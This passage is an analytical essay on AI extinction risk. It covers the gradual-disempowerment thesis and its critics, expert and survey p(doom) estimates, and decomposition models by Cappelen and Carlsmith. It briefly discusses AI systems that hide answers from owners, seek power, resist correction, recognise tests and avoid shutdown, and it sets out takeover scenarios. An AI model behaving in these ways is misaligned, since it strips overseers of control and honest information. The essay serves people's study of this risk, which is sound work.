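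Tom Davidson, in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, highlights the paper's point that cultures have so far had to keep people productive, and therefore alive. For example, a movement that persuaded everyone to stop eating would not last. Once nobody needs human labour, an idea that is bad for people could spread without weakening the economy that supports it. *Memetic Capture* (2026) goes further and argues that the spiral starts with culture, because people's values shape how they run the economy and the state. Its main evidence is that recommendation algorithms on social media have already radicalised politics and shifted elections, though researchers still dispute how large those effects were.

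Oil states offer a rough real-world comparison. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) cites Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman as countries that live off oil and so have little incentive to look after their citizens. It says most of those citizens live in abject poverty. That is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, where most citizens are fairly comfortable but have very little say in how their monarchs govern. The comparison therefore supports the claim about lost influence much better than the claim about poverty. Norway was already a democracy when it found oil in 1969, and it has remained one. But it still taxes wages heavily, so it has never quite been in the position the thesis describes.

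The paper on token taxes recommends taxing the pieces of text that AI models process, and passing the law before governments lose the incentive to do so. The timing makes sense, but the tax would also free the state from relying on wage taxes. The tax would protect people better if the law gave them a firm right to the money.

The route from lost influence to extinction is less clear. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) presents it as a flowchart in which capable AI is widely adopted, displaces people from paid work and leaves them unable to afford what they need to survive. Kulveit and his co-authors argue that a decent human life takes substantial resources, which people with no influence might not be able to keep. In both accounts, people die because nobody provides for them, which doesn't require a hostile AI.

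### Owners, voters and honest advisers

Davidson finds the thesis convincing only if the AI systems are misaligned or a small group of people ends up with the power. He worries much more about AI systems that seek power. People would still own the AI companies and could have AI systems invest for them as skilfully as any rival. An owner could also ask her AI adviser where a policy was leading, and change it if the adviser said that in 40 years no human would control the company.

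This safeguard fails only if the adviser hides the answer, which would be ordinary misalignment, or the owner hears it and carries on. People do carry on in such situations. She might expect a less careful competitor to win if she slowed down, or she might be content with a century of wealth and not care what came after it. Even an aligned adviser can't make her trust her competitors or care about the distant future.

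*Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*, a later version of the paper, says that aligning individual AI systems with their designers' intentions is not enough. An AI might faithfully serve a ministry or a corporation whose interests no longer match those of any person. Britain's tax authority, for example, collects money in the king's name, but he has no real say over how the government spends it.

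Co-author David Duvenaud made a similar comparison when talking to Rob Wiblin. English aristocrats owned the land and had political connections, yet they mostly missed out on the new wealth of the Industrial Revolution, and kings who had once held absolute power became figureheads. The comparison shows that formal ownership doesn't guarantee lasting control, but it is poor evidence that control is lost quietly, since Parliament's supporters beheaded Charles I and later drove out James II. If AI followed that pattern, the result would look more like an ordinary takeover.

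In a comment on Kulveit's post, Matthew Barnett asked whether a gradual and peaceful loss of human power might be good from an impartial point of view. The aristocrats' decline wasn't a tragedy, since an aristocrat could lose his privileges and still live well in a society that other people ran. That example is reassuring if humans keep a smaller share of power and wealth that is still enough to protect them, but much less so if they lose every means of objecting.

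Owners and voters therefore have a real chance of stopping the process, especially if they act while the economy still needs them. If the owners succeed but the voters don't, the most likely result is extreme inequality, with a few people controlling the AI and everyone else dependent on them. That could last a very long time without killing anyone.

### What earlier automation can tell us

Machines have replaced human labour for more than two centuries, and over that time people in industrial countries have mostly gained income and political rights. That record is evidence against a general fear of automation. It is weaker evidence against gradual disempowerment, because workers who lost jobs to machines could usually move into others and states still needed them, whereas the thesis is about AI that does nearly everything better and more cheaply than people. Likewise, the 2026 figures on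 firms adopting AI can't confirm the thesis, since people still do most of the work.

*Organizing Intelligence* (November 2026) uses an economic model to examine how quickly AI could replace people in firms. In one version, firms gradually reduce their human share as AI improves. In the other, some firms use only machines and others only people, and a small improvement in AI can make the machine-only firms cheaper and drive all the human-only firms out of business. The model allows both to happen in turn, so unemployment could rise slowly and then jump. Voters might spend years adjusting to the slow rise and have little time to respond to the jump. But the model covers only employment, so it doesn't test whether governments would stop serving people who had no work.

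People may also fight back. Jedlička cites the Luddites, who broke textile machinery in 1811 and 1812, and the farm labourers who destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s. He thinks today's workers are better placed to organise because many are highly skilled, and Hollywood's writers have already gone on strike for rules on AI. He also doubts that the outcome would be the "global and permanent" one that Kulveit and his co-authors fear, because Europe, China and the United States have such different institutions.

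Resistance doesn't always work, though. Cappelen and colleagues say that unrest among workers has mostly delayed automation, and they know of no good example where it led to a permanent ban. They do mention New Jersey, where drivers still can't pump their own petrol because of a law that grew out of worries about automation. Unrest in one country also does little to change policy in another, and any country that refused AI could fall behind economically. Kulveit and his co-authors expect AI-enhanced security forces to contain a revolt. Jedlička thinks this deserves much more attention than they give it.

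He expects that people's anticipation of superintelligence may itself cause a sudden social rupture between groups that depend on AI and those it has displaced. The printing press similarly contributed to long religious wars by helping the Reformation spread. Conflict over AI might prevent gradual disempowerment and still do enormous damage.

### Lasting misery without extinction

Vredenburgh (2025), in *AI survival stories, types of risk, and the precautionary principle*, argues that it would be an existential catastrophe if people survived but lived badly for ever, and that Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne were wrong to leave lasting low welfare off their list. AI systems might compete with people for resources until the average human life was bad enough to be comparable to extinction.

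In their reply, Cappelen and colleagues accept that other definitions can be useful but doubt that this outcome is likely. They consider three futures: humans and AI systems coexist peacefully, humans control AI, or AI controls humans. They find it hard to see how either of the first two would produce lasting misery, unless controlling AI took so many resources that people had only enough left to survive. If AI is in control and wants the resources people use, they ask why it would leave people enough to survive, since the same pressure should push them below subsistence and kill them.

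This is a good argument if nothing resists the pressure. An AI that gains by taking most of people's food usually gains by taking the rest too. But something could stop it before then. People might be useful to it alive, as animals are to farmers, who keep many of them in miserable conditions. A law might forbid an AI to kill people without guaranteeing them anything beyond food, or the AI might care slightly that humanity exists but hardly at all how people live.

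They also treat "humans" as a single group in their second future. If a few hundred people controlled the AI systems, everyone else could be poor indefinitely even though humans were technically in charge. That is close to Davidson's more plausible version of gradual disempowerment, so lasting low welfare deserves more weight than they give it in their reply.

How bad an outcome is and how suddenly it arrives are separate matters. A nuclear war could quickly reduce the survivors to subsistence. AI systems could gather power slowly for decades, then kill everyone in a day.

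### Caution in small steps

Vredenburgh compares accumulative risk to a financial crisis. Banks gradually hold less cash, and for years nothing goes wrong, because a bank that runs short can borrow from another. Then a shock hits when too many banks are short at once. Cappelen and his co-authors suggested that a serious accident might persuade people to ban dangerous AI. Vredenburgh points out that a system like this may produce no such accident until it is too late.

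She also thinks it would be hard to apply the precautionary principle, which is roughly that decision-makers should avoid policies that are likely enough to cause very serious harm. Suppose a regulator rejects anything that adds more than a 1% risk of catastrophe, and companies propose 1,000 uses of AI that each add 0.02%. The regulator approves every one, and the total risk comes to about 18%. It would reject the same proposals if it judged them together, but the principle leaves open whether it should.

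Cappelen and his co-authors agree that this is a serious political problem but think an ideal regulator could solve it. Each year of AI development makes the next year's harder to prevent, so the regulator should count that effect as part of this year's risk. At some point the accumulated risk will cross the limit, and development should stop then, even if the latest step was tiny.

A real regulator would still have to know when that point had come. Vredenburgh suggests monitoring society's resilience roughly the way central banks have stress-tested banks since the financial crisis. Central banks can run these tests because they know approximately how much cash each bank holds and how much it owes. Nobody has comparable figures for how much disruption a society can take.

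## How probable experts think extinction is, and what the estimates are worth

Nobody can calculate the probability of human extinction from measurements, but many experts give estimates. A person's p(doom) is their stated probability that AI will cause extinction or a comparable catastrophe. Since the outcome and time span vary, a p(doom) means little unless you know what question the person was answering.

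### Estimates from 2026

The Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) reports that Evan Hubinger puts the chance of human extinction in the next decade at over 10%. His estimate is one of the clearest because it covers a specific outcome and time span. On 9 September BBC Newsnight asked Geoffrey Hinton whether he agreed. He answered that 10% seemed "not an unreasonable estimate" but that nobody knew how to estimate it, according to NDTV Profit's *'10% Doesn't Seem Unreasonable'*. NDTV's *Could AI Kill All Humans Within 10 Years?* quotes him as saying it would be "very foolish" to assume a risk as low as 1%. Hinton was accepting the interviewer's figure rather than reporting a calculation.

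Hinton's own usual figure is 10–20%, but he attaches it to different outcomes. In NDTV Profit's *Godfather Of AI Takes On Nvidia's Jensen Huang Playing Down Slowdown Call*, it is the risk of "catastrophic harm", and he calls it a gut feeling. In an October interview with the Guardian, summarised by the Chinese news site ifeng, it is the risk of extinction over the coming decades. Taken literally, the two answers together imply that almost any catastrophe would cause extinction. But Hinton told the Guardian that he wasn't predicting anything. He wanted to get across that something extremely serious could really happen, and compared it to being told that a car has a 10% chance of overturning. You wouldn't need a more precise figure to decide not to get in.

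Other people who have worked at the leading laboratories give higher estimates. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) cites some of them, including about 50% from Geoffrey Irving and 70%, which it attributes to Marcus Williams of OpenAI. Irving gave his in a series of interviews by the non-profit Palisade Research. According to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind gave at least 10% in the same series, and considers that absurdly high. Palisade admits that its sample isn't representative, because it found people through its own contacts and safety researchers are over-represented. At the other extreme, Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, says in Hindustan Times' *‘0 per cent chance’* that there is no chance of the world ending by 2030.

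Surveys cover more people, and AI Impacts, Katja Grace's research group, published the fourth round of its survey of AI researchers in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that the group collected the answers in December 2024, so the respondents were not reacting to Coxon or to the attack on Hugging Face. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) covers a panel of 272 experts who considered much milder outcomes than extinction.

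| Who | Outcome | Time span | Date of answer | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evan Hubinger | AI kills all humans | The next decade | September 2026 | Over 10% |
| Geoffrey Hinton, BBC | AI kills all humans | A decade | September 2026 | 10% is "not an unreasonable estimate" |
| Geoffrey Hinton, the Guardian | Human extinction | The coming decades | October 2026 | 10–20% |
| Geoffrey Irving | Human extinction | None given | 2026 | About 50% |
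| Marcus Williams | Human extinction, if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown | Three years | September 2026 | 70% |
| Jensen Huang | The end of the world | By 2030 | September 2026 | 0% |
| AI Impacts' survey | Human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power | No limit | December 2024 | Median 10%, mean 18.3% |
| Panel of 272 experts | Harm such as over a million deaths or over $100 billion in losses | Five years | Late 2025 | At least 10% for 18 of 24 kinds of risk |

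The Forecasting Research Institute runs a panel of AI experts and superforecasters (people with unusually good records in forecasting contests), who make dated predictions that it can later score. In late spring 2026 it asked them about an AI catastrophe that would kill at least 10% of the world's population. At that threshold, about 800 million people would die and more than seven billion would survive. In an article that Insider.gr carries in Greek, Bloomberg concluded that AI probably won't kill us all but that the odds are disturbingly high, and called the institute's polls the best attempt it knew of to answer the question.

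Several estimates in the table are 10%, but they differ greatly in what they cover. Hubinger gives a 10% chance that everyone will be dead by about 2036. The median researcher in AI Impacts' survey gave 10% with no deadline, and could count futures in which people survive but have no power. If Hubinger's risk stayed at 10% a decade until 2100, the total would be about 54%. He didn't say it would, and he may well expect the danger to come all at once or not at all, but he is clearly much more worried than the typical researcher who also gave 10%.

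Huang and Hubinger, on the other hand, don't strictly contradict each other, since all the danger could come after 2030. Geo News' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang slams 'AI godfather' over warning* (2026) reports that Huang told an interviewer that a scientist having said Hinton's figure doesn't make it scientific. He is right, but 0% isn't scientific either, and it is the bolder claim, because under the ordinary rules of probability no evidence could raise it.

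### How the question changes the answer

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) describes the 2023 round of AI Impacts' survey, which reached 2,778 researchers. It is the best place to see how much wording matters, because different groups of researchers answered different versions of the question about extinction.

| Version | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 5% | 16.2% |
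| The same, within the next 100 years | 5% | 14.4% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI causes the same outcome | 10% | 19.4% |

The number in the bottom row should be the lowest of the three, or at least no higher than the one in the top row. Losing control of AI is only one way in which advances in AI could kill everyone, since terrorists could also do it with an obedient AI. Yet researchers gave the narrower event the higher probability. Each researcher answered only one version of the question, so no individual was inconsistent, but the group was, probably because mentioning loss of control helped people imagine how the disaster might happen. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman found the same effect in the early 1980s, when professional forecasters judged a break in relations between the United States and the Soviet Union more likely if the question added a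 Soviet invasion of Poland.

The wording also affected how many respondents gave extinction or severe disempowerment more than a 10% chance. IFLScience quotes the survey team as putting the share between 41.2% and 51.4%. Another question asked how good or bad advanced AI would be overall, and 38% gave "extremely bad" outcomes at least a 10% chance.

IFLScience also describes the 5% median as a mean, which is an easy mistake to make, but the two can differ widely. If nine researchers say 5% and a tenth says 95%, the median is 5% and the mean is 14%. People can therefore make the same survey sound reassuring or frightening by choosing which figure to quote.

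Between 2023 and 2024, the median answer to the general question doubled from 5% to 10%, while the mean rose only from 16.2% to 18.3%. People tend to give round numbers, so the median can jump from 5% to 10% when just a few people near the middle change their minds. The rise in worry is probably real but much smaller than a doubling.

The survey's answers about timing depended heavily on the wording. As Portfolio reports, the 2024 respondents thought there was an even chance that by 2042 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. When the survey asked instead when it would be possible to automate every occupation, the date was 2098. An occupation is a collection of tasks, so machines that could do every task should be able to do every occupation too. AI Impacts doesn't know why the answers are 56 years apart. If wording can shift researchers' answers to a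 fairly concrete question by half a century, the difference between 5% and 10% for extinction isn't good evidence about the actual risk.

Definitions cause as much trouble as wording. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists personal estimates that run from below 0.01% for Yann LeCun to 99.9% for the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, with Paul Christiano at 46%. In the 2023 post from which that figure comes, 46% was Christiano's probability that humanity would somehow irreversibly mess up its future within ten years of building powerful AI. The same post gave 22% for an AI takeover and 20% for most people dying in that period. A list of estimates that most of us will die would have to put him at less than half the figure that usually appears beside his name. (In September 2026 he spoke only of a "meaningful risk" of losing control irreversibly in the very near term, as quoted in Chivers (2026),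 *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*. That avoids false precision, but one reader will take it to mean 3% and another 40%.)

The panel of 272 experts used a low threshold for "catastrophe", so its estimates are little help in judging the probability of extinction. Hurricane Katrina did more than $100 billion of damage in 2005, so an AI "catastrophe" by the panel's definition could be about as bad as one very destructive storm. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* adds that civilisation-scale damage to democracy or privacy would also qualify. If the 18 risks were independent and each had a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe in five years, the probability of at least one would be about 85%. The risks overlap, so the true probability is lower.

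### Who answers

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a survey of people attending a Harvard event on the subject, which used a slightly altered version of AI Impacts' question. Their mean answer before the event was 50.5%, about three times the mean among the researchers AI Impacts surveyed in 2023. People who attend such an event are likely to be more worried than most.

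AI Impacts tries to avoid this by inviting everyone who has published recently at six leading venues. It sent 19,874 invitations in the 2024 round, received 2,052 responses and analysed 1,580. Across the three versions of the extinction question, 51% of 1,489 people gave a probability of at least 10%. That is about 760 researchers, or just under 4% of those invited, and the views of those who didn't reply are unknown. Worried people might be keener to reply, which would make the result too high. It could also be too low, because AI Impacts thinks staff at the leading companies are under-represented, since they now publish less, and some of those companies' safety researchers are among the most worried people in the field. Grace, who has led all four rounds, wrote AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the methodology because she thought misunderstandings had led people to underrate it.

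A much more comforting figure appeared alongside a feature in *Nature* in April 2026: only 3% of AI scientists name extinction as their top worry. Portfolio describes a matching figure from a study of more than 4,000 AI researchers, 3% of whom named existential risk when asked an open question about their main concern.

This doesn't conflict with AI Impacts' results, because it measures what worries people most rather than how likely they think extinction is. Someone can think there is a 10% chance of extinction and still worry more about deepfakes, which already exist.

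Answers to an open question also reflect only what comes to mind first. AI Impacts showed its respondents a list of possible problems and asked how concerning each one was. False information such as deepfakes came top, with 83% calling it a substantial or extreme concern, but 46% said the same of a powerful AI with badly set goals. So AI researchers rarely think of extinction first, but nearly half of AI Impacts' respondents take one of the main routes to it seriously when asked about it. The 3% figure is good evidence of researchers' priorities but almost no evidence of how probable they think extinction is.

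### Four chances to survive

Most people in these surveys presumably wrote down whatever number felt right. A more careful method is to break the question into parts. Cappelen and colleagues treat the four ways of surviving in *AI Survival Stories* as layers of protection: a technical plateau, a ban, alignment and oversight. Humanity is destroyed only if all four fail. They compare this to tossing up to four differently weighted coins, where one head is enough to save everyone.

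Let a be the chance that the science stalls, b the chance of a ban if it doesn't, c the chance that alignment works if there is no ban either, and d the chance that oversight works if everything before it has failed. Then

P(doom) = (1 − a) × (1 − b) × (1 − c) × (1 − d)

Cappelen and colleagues work this out for several imaginary people.

| | Plateau | Ban | Alignment | Oversight | P(doom) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
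| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% |
| Has most faith in alignment | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 21.6% |
| Has most faith in a ban | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 47.9% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 65.6% |

The strong optimist is nine times as confident as the pessimist in each layer, and so gives a probability of doom 6,561 times lower. (Cappelen and colleagues mistakenly say that the optimist's chance of *survival* is 6,561 times higher, when it is about three times higher.) Fairly ordinary disagreements about each layer therefore produce enormous disagreements about the total, which partly explains why published estimates vary so much.

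They conclude that the risk is probably at least 5%, and that anyone who gives a lower figure has to be very confident that something will prevent the catastrophe. Suppose there is an 80% chance that a plateau or a ban will prevent extremely powerful AI. To keep the overall risk below 5%, alignment or oversight would need a more than 75% chance of working in the remaining 20% of cases.

This is a useful discipline, but the result depends on their broad definition of doom and their long time horizon. Some of the layers are much less likely to hold over a few thousand years. For example, a ban with a 99.9% chance of surviving each year would have only a 37% chance of lasting a thousand years. The 6.25% is also an illustration rather than a measurement, and it can't be treated as roughly agreeing with Hubinger's figure for the next decade.

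The word "if" in the definitions of b, c and d is easy to overlook. Suppose AI is equally likely to be fairly easy to keep safe, with each layer having a 90% chance of holding, or very hard, with each having a 10% chance. The chance that all four layers fail is 0.01% in the first case and 65.6% in the second, which averages to about 33%. A reader who overlooked the "if" would multiply the four layers' average chances of failing, 50% each, and get 6.25%.

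The careless reader goes wrong because each failure makes it more likely that we are in the hard case. Somebody who answered the questions properly would give the first layer a 50% chance of working. Assuming all the earlier layers had failed, they would give the second 18%, the third 11% and the last 10%. Cappelen and colleagues ask for these conditional estimates. People may not be able to supply them, because they would have to imagine vividly that alignment has already failed and then ask afresh whether oversight would work.

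Leonard Dung suggested that aligned AIs might restrain the others, which is a way to survive that the model leaves out. It may leave out more, so he objected that its answer is only an upper bound. If such a rescue had a 30% chance of working after all four layers had failed, the model's 6.25% would fall to about 4.4%.

In their replies, Cappelen and colleagues accept this in principle but doubt it makes much difference. They compare it to estimating whether a friend will come to your party. You think of the obvious reasons for staying away, such as illness, a better party or a babysitter who cancels. There could be other reasons, but it would be odd if your friend stayed away for one of them.

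The party analogy is less helpful than it sounds, because we have often seen people miss parties and know why they do, but nobody has seen a civilisation survive superintelligence. Dung also found a missing item almost at once, which suggests there could be more. He is therefore right about the direction of the error, but nobody can say how large it is.

However, in the same replies, they mention that the United States and China might fight a nuclear war over AI without anyone ever building a very powerful system. Under the model, that would count as surviving AI, because the science had stalled. So even with perfect inputs, the model gives an upper bound only on the risk of destruction by AI systems, not on the risk of every disaster AI might bring about.

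### Six steps to disaster

In his report on power-seeking AI, Joe Carlsmith listed what would have to happen for misaligned AI to cause an existential catastrophe by 2070 and gave each step a probability, assuming that the earlier ones had happened.

| Step | Carlsmith's probability |
|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build AI that plans, is aware of its situation and outperforms people at important tasks | 65% |
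| There are strong incentives to build it | 80% |
| Aligned versions are much harder to build than misaligned ones that are still attractive to use | 40% |
| Some of these systems seek power in ways that do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

The product is about 5%. Carlsmith later raised his estimate to over 10%.

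Carlsmith's chain makes it easy to see where someone disagrees. LeCun would presumably give the third step a very low probability, and Narayanan and Kapoor would dispute the fifth. The chain also leaves out every other route to catastrophe, including engineered plagues and a gradual loss of influence, so this method tends to underestimate the total probability. Dung therefore suggested using this kind of model for a lower bound and the four-layer kind for an upper bound. That would work if the inputs were reliable, but Carlsmith's doubled within about a year of his writing them down.

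Long chains are also unreliable because few people like to call any single step 99% certain. Six steps at 80% each give 26%. If every step is split in two and the same caution leads someone to give each of the twelve halves 80%, the result is 7%, though nothing about the world has changed. The four-layer model can go wrong in the same way, since anyone who keeps thinking of further safeguards and gives each a modest chance of working can bring the estimated probability of doom as close to zero as they like.

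Cappelen and colleagues also note that their estimates fit well with AI Impacts' survey. This agreement is weak evidence, because anyone choosing plausible inputs for a model like this has usually seen the surveys first. These models are more useful for working out what someone would have to believe to accept a given estimate than for finding the right one.

### Whether anyone can test these numbers

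Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, and Michael Vermeer of RAND complain that claims about extinction from AI cannot be tested. This complaint is close to right about the headline numbers. We can check a weather forecaster who says there is a 10% chance of rain, because there are hundreds of such days and it should rain on about a tenth of them. We can't check an extinction estimate this way, because humanity can go extinct only once and nobody would be alive afterwards to compare the estimate with the outcome.

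Survival would also be weak evidence about whose estimate was right. Suppose one expert gives a 10% chance of extinction by 2036, another gives 1%, and you consider them equally likely to be right. If humanity survives to 2036, you should favour the second expert by only about 52% to 48%. A sceptic would therefore be wrong to take ten years of survival as proof that the worriers were mistaken.

But Huang's 0% can't be tested either, so the complaint doesn't justify ignoring the risk. Many of the claims behind a p(doom) can be tested. Vermeer's own study tested one by looking hard for a physical route to extinction. Researchers can also test whether models resist correction or recognise tests. A reader who learns that pandemics are harder to engineer than Hubinger thinks should lower the estimate, even if nobody can say by how much.

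The Forecasting Research Institute tries to get round the problem by asking experts about events that will be settled sooner. In its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, experts see a roughly 25% chance that two more of the eight largest democracies will slide into authoritarianism by 2040 if AI progress is rapid. In principle, people who answer such questions accurately deserve more trust on questions nobody can score.

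So far this hasn't helped much. In 2022 the institute held a tournament in which superforecasters and specialists estimated various risks to humanity. The median AI specialist gave a 3% chance of extinction from AI by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. Individual answers ranged from about one in a million to 37%, even with the most extreme tenth excluded.

The tournament also included short-term questions, such as whether an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Specialists put the chance at roughly 9% and superforecasters at about 2%, and it happened in July 2025. This is a reason to be wary of relying on superforecasters about AI progress, but it doesn't show that the pessimists are right about extinction. When the institute scored the early questions, it found that the more accurate participants were neither more nor less worried about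 extinction than the others.

### Why experts disagree

After the tournament, the institute brought together 22 people from the two ends of the range to find out what they disagreed about, and published the results in 2024. The concerned group, all specialists, gave a median probability of 20% to an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100. The sceptics, mostly superforecasters, gave 0.12%. The two groups read each other's arguments and talked for weeks, but neither changed its estimates much.

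The participants also looked for questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and would change people's minds. One of the best was whether outside evaluators would find that AI systems could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. But they expected the answer to close only about a twentieth of the gap between them. This is the best support for Khlaaf and Vermeer's complaint, because it comes from people who were trying to make the question testable.

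The two groups were much closer when asked about the next thousand years. The sceptics gave a 30% chance that AI would lead to extinction, a major fall in population or very low wellbeing, and the concerned group gave 40%. Some convergence was to be expected, because these outcomes are broader than extinction alone. But the answers suggest that many sceptics do see a risk from AI, and think that powerful AI is further off or that its effects will arrive slowly enough for people to respond.

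Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) reached a similar conclusion without bringing participants together. They used several language models to break down the arguments guests made on 493 episodes of Lex Fridman's podcast into their premises, including unstated ones, and sort these into facts, forecasts, causes, values and definitions. *Why They Disagree* then compares optimistic and pessimistic arguments about extinction to find premises that cannot both be true. Some of these conflicts would disappear if another were settled, and the paper calls the rest "root" disagreements.

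| Kind of premise | Share of all premises | Share of root disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| Causes | 28.6% | 40.1% |
| Forecasts | 10.7% | 25.7% |
| Facts | 38.6% | 19.0% |
| Values | 16.6% | 11.1% |

Definitions make up the small remainder. Causes and forecasts account for about two thirds of the root disagreements, and facts and values account for a smaller share of them than of the conversation. The two columns would match if people had disagreed equally about everything they said.

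LeCun and Yampolskiy both think extinction would be terrible, and they broadly agree about what AI can do at present. They disagree about how AI will develop and whether a serious failure would be recoverable. LeCun expects superintelligence to arrive gradually, and thinks that a large number of good AI systems would make failures recoverable. Yampolskiy expects systems that keep improving and rewriting themselves, with no second chance after a serious failure.

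The method has limits. Guests on one podcast, many of them there to talk about technology, aren't a fair sample of experts. About three quarters of the conclusions relied on at least one premise that the speaker had left unsaid, so the language models had to guess it, though two human coders checked the results for 30 speakers. Nearly everyone agrees that the worst outcome would be bad, so it isn't surprising that values rarely divide people on this subject. Values mattered considerably more when Koçak and colleagues looked at arguments about AI companions.

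Still, the podcast study and the institute's project reached similar results by very different methods, which makes the finding more believable. The finding also fits the estimates. Hubinger's high figure for the next decade depends on AI soon learning to improve itself. Portfolio reports that the median expert on the institute's panel expects far less progress than the heads of the leading laboratories do. Someone who thinks superintelligence is 40 years away could agree with Hubinger completely about alignment and still put the probability of extinction by 2036 close to zero.

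Values also affect what people decide to do about the risk. In AI Impacts' survey, where researchers gave extinction or disempowerment a median probability of 10%, 34% wanted AI development over the next five years to go faster than at present and 34% wanted it to go slower. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a newer survey in which more than half favoured slowing or stopping the most advanced work. The events of 2026 may have changed some minds, but the two surveys asked different questions, and on this subject that can be enough to produce a majority.
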